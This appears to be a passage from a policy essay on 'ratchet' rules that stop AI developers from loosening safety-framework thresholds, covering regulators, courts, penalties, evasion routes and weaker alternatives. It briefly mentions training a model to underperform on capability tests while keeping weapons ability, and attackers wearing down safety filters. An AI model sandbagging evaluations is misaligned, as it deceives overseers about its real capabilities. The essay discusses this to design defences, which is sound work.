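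Outsiders can reach conclusions that are inconvenient for a developer when they have access and are free to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The next month, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also refers to a doubling, so if the two measures are similar, the company may be near the point where its commitments to delay apply.

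#### Regulators and courts

A regulator gains no revenue from a release, but it may struggle to judge the evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the US government's shortage of technical expertise and doubt that an agency could easily keep a technical trigger up to date. Regulators also answer to politicians. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official in charge, so an administration that wanted faster releases could choose someone who would approve every exception.

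Courts are better protected from this. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino explains that Anthropic wants the Department of Commerce to be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's response to its critics did not fix the draft's problems.

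The leaked draft required such a case to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A ratchet case would be much simpler. It would only have to show that the revision had released A from the filter, not that A would cause a disaster. The developer would then have to justify an exception. The stricter version would apply until the court ruled, so a delay would not leave the public unprotected.

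The most sensible arrangement is probably for an assigned auditor to examine the evidence and a regulator to decide. Either the developer or people who object to the change could then appeal to a court. Where no law exists, a developer could give the decision to an outside nonprofit and promise not to overrule it, but this is weaker because the developer can cancel the arrangement.

### What happens after a breach?

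Above all, an unapproved loosening should have no effect. If the developer raised the threshold to 70 without approval, A would still need its filter under the old text, and the developer would have to restore it. Whether to fine the developer would be decided afterwards. A fine alone might not be enough, because a rich company might be willing to pay it for an early release.

Penalties could follow Ball's draft statute, which would treat a breach of its framework provisions as an unfair or deceptive practice and let the Federal Trade Commission seek civil penalties and court orders. A developer that had substantially complied in good faith would have 30 days to correct minor technical defects. A ratchet rule needs similar leniency, or a company might be afraid to fix a typing error. But the leniency should not cover removing a safeguard from a model.

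Restoring the filter doesn't help if the developer has already published A's weights. For models that people can download, approval has to come before release, and the penalty has to be large enough to deter the first breach.

### How developers could still get around the rule

#### Vague thresholds

The direction test only works if someone can tell which models the old text covers. Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. If it changed "substantially" to "significantly", nobody could tell whether the threshold had gone up.

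Pistillo notes that the British government has recommended defining thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that any two observers with the same information would agree on the result. In the cyberattack example from METR's template, a model reaches the threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

Companies sometimes have more precise criteria than they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" but kept a list of the weapons capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, and shared it only with selected organisations. A regulator could keep such lists confidential and apply the direction test to them.

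Precedents would also help stop developers from loosening vague thresholds. Once a developer has found that model A meets such a threshold, A becomes a fixed example of what the threshold means. A later model that does better than A on the same tests should also count as meeting the threshold, even if the developer has since reworded it.

#### Late findings

A developer could also avoid the rule by never concluding whether a model has the capability. Starting coverage when the developer "cannot rule out" the capability fixes this only if the developer has to test for it. The rule should say when to test, such as before each of the three stages that OpenAI describes. If a model passes an early-warning score and the developer hasn't ruled out the capability within 30 days, coverage could begin automatically and date back to the day of the test. Findings by outside assessors should count too.

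Testing during training will never be perfect. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are also hardest to detect.

#### Relabelled models

A developer might rename model A, retrain it slightly and present it as a new product. Ball's draft counts fine-tuned versions as models and would make developers describe how they track training runs and the resulting files. An auditor could use such records to trace a renamed model back to A. The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights, or adding a new feature, as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new risk assessment.

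Whether a safety commitment applies can depend as much on how a developer classifies a release as on how it classifies the model. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether Amazon's promise not to deploy dangerous models without safeguards covered deployment to its own staff, because some passages mentioned only public deployment. If a developer has already applied the broader reading, which includes internal deployment, a ratchet should preserve it.

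The compromise lock makes relabelling less useful, because any later model that matches A's score is covered anyway. But it gives developers an incentive to keep a model's score just below A's. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the same incentive under computing thresholds, and warn that regulators would respond with expensive audits. A developer could train a model to do badly on the exam while leaving it able to help with weapons. Testers would need private questions and the freedom to try other methods.

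#### Weaker safeguards in practice

Suppose the framework still requires a filter that blocks 95 per cent of weapons requests, but the developer replaces its set of test requests. The filter blocks 95 per cent of the new set but only 80 per cent of the old one. The threshold and the target haven't changed, but the protection is weaker. As with the exam, the remedy is to test the old and new filters on both sets.

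A filter can also weaken without any decision by the developer, because attackers learn to defeat it. The direction test would not detect this, but regular testing would. METR's template includes updated safety reports at least every six months for many of the most capable models.

Some exemptions can take effect without any revision to the developer's policy. METR's template has one, adapted from the EU's Code of Practice, that exempts a model from the security measures if anyone can download a more capable one. A model can therefore become exempt when a better downloadable model is released. That may be reasonable, since thieves gain little by stealing an inferior model, but the developer should have to report that it is using the exemption so that others can check the comparison.

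#### Outdated tests

In time, every new model might score above 90 on the biology exam, including harmless ones. The developer could apply for an exception, but planning for new tests from the start would be better. For example, the developer could run the old and new exams on several models for six months and choose the new threshold so that every protected model stays covered. The switch would pass the direction test, and later models would get a better exam.

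Pistillo suggests safety cases as another source of evidence. He wants each framework to commit the developer to making one at fixed milestones and revising the framework in light of it. If the developer can't persuasively show that the risk is low enough, it should strengthen the safeguards. A ratchet rule would allow this, since it always permits tightening.

Whether companies can make good safety cases is less certain. When Pistillo wrote in 2025, none had published one for a frontier model. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that companies have less than a 20 per cent chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, according to its November 2026 post, so the idea is at least becoming practical. A weak safety case might still help show that a test is out of date, but it should not be enough to justify releasing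 a covered model.

### Weaker alternatives

Several simpler measures would prevent some of the same behaviour at a lower cost:

| Measure | What happens to model A | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A norm against late weakening | It can lose its filter at once, but critics object | Late changes by companies that value their reputation | Very little |
| A 60-day waiting period | It loses its filter after 60 days | Hurried changes | The same delay for good and bad changes |
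| Outside review without a veto | It can lose its filter once the review is out | Changes that the developer can't defend publicly | Reviewers' time and access to secrets |
| Common thresholds | It keeps its filter unless the standard changes | Developers choosing their own threshold | Slow decisions, and mistakes that affect everyone |
| The full ratchet | It keeps its filter unless an exception applies | Most loosening for covered models | All of the above costs, plus some blocked corrections |

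#### A norm

Greenblatt proposed the norm after Anthropic decided to relax its security standard on insiders shortly before the standard applied. He thinks people should expect companies not to weaken a policy substantially just as it comes into use. He would treat such a change as somewhat bad by default, especially if the company doesn't explain it well, but accepts that a reasonable company might sometimes make one. He argues that published policies are valuable partly because outsiders can comment on them in advance and press for improvements. A last-minute change may leave outsiders no time to respond.

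One reply was that companies often understand a risk better as the decision approaches, so even an unbiased company might loosen its policy late. This is a fair objection to a ban, but a weaker one to Greenblatt's norm, which requires only a good explanation. The norm's main weakness is that companies that care least about criticism are the most likely to ignore it.

#### A waiting period

A waiting period would give critics time to respond before a change took effect. Even a short public comment period would improve on most current frameworks.

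The length of the waiting period before a framework change takes effect matters. In a November 2026 post, Anthropic announced a different kind of waiting period: it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. The company's choice suggests that developers setting their own waiting periods will prefer short ones. If a framework change took effect after only 14 days, a developer could propose it two weeks before a release without delaying the release.

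A longer delay can be useful in itself. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said this had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. But a waiting period ends even if no one finds the change convincing.

#### Mandatory outside review

A reviewer could publish an opinion on each loosening without having the power to stop it. This would expose poor arguments, and a developer might withdraw a change rather than defend it against a critical review, but it could also ignore the review. Reviewers would need to see confidential test results, and they would have the same independence problems as auditors with a veto.

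#### Common thresholds

If a regulator or standards body set the thresholds, a developer could not raise its own. Common thresholds would also make companies easier to compare. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that one company might pause a model under its own tests while another released one that worked in much the same way.

Pistillo proposes listing the smaller skills that make up a dangerous capability, which he calls precursory capabilities. This would make the thresholds more precise as well as shared. In an invented example, the list for a cyberattack on a power station might include finding an unknown flaw, moving through the network and avoiding detection. Developers would test for each skill and apply safeguards before a model had all of them. If a company later dropped a skill from its framework, outsiders would notice.

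The main objection is that an international standard usually takes about three years. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum lead work on a first list, starting with the skills experts already agree on, and that official bodies refine it later. An industry consortium similarly developed a test of computer servers' energy efficiency before it became part of an international standard. But the Forum's members are the developers themselves, so their first draft may set the thresholds too high.

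Even with common thresholds, developers would control their own test results unless someone else ran the tests. Whoever set the thresholds could also raise them under industry pressure, which would loosen the requirements on every company's models at once. A regulator or standards body that set thresholds would therefore need its own ratchet rule.
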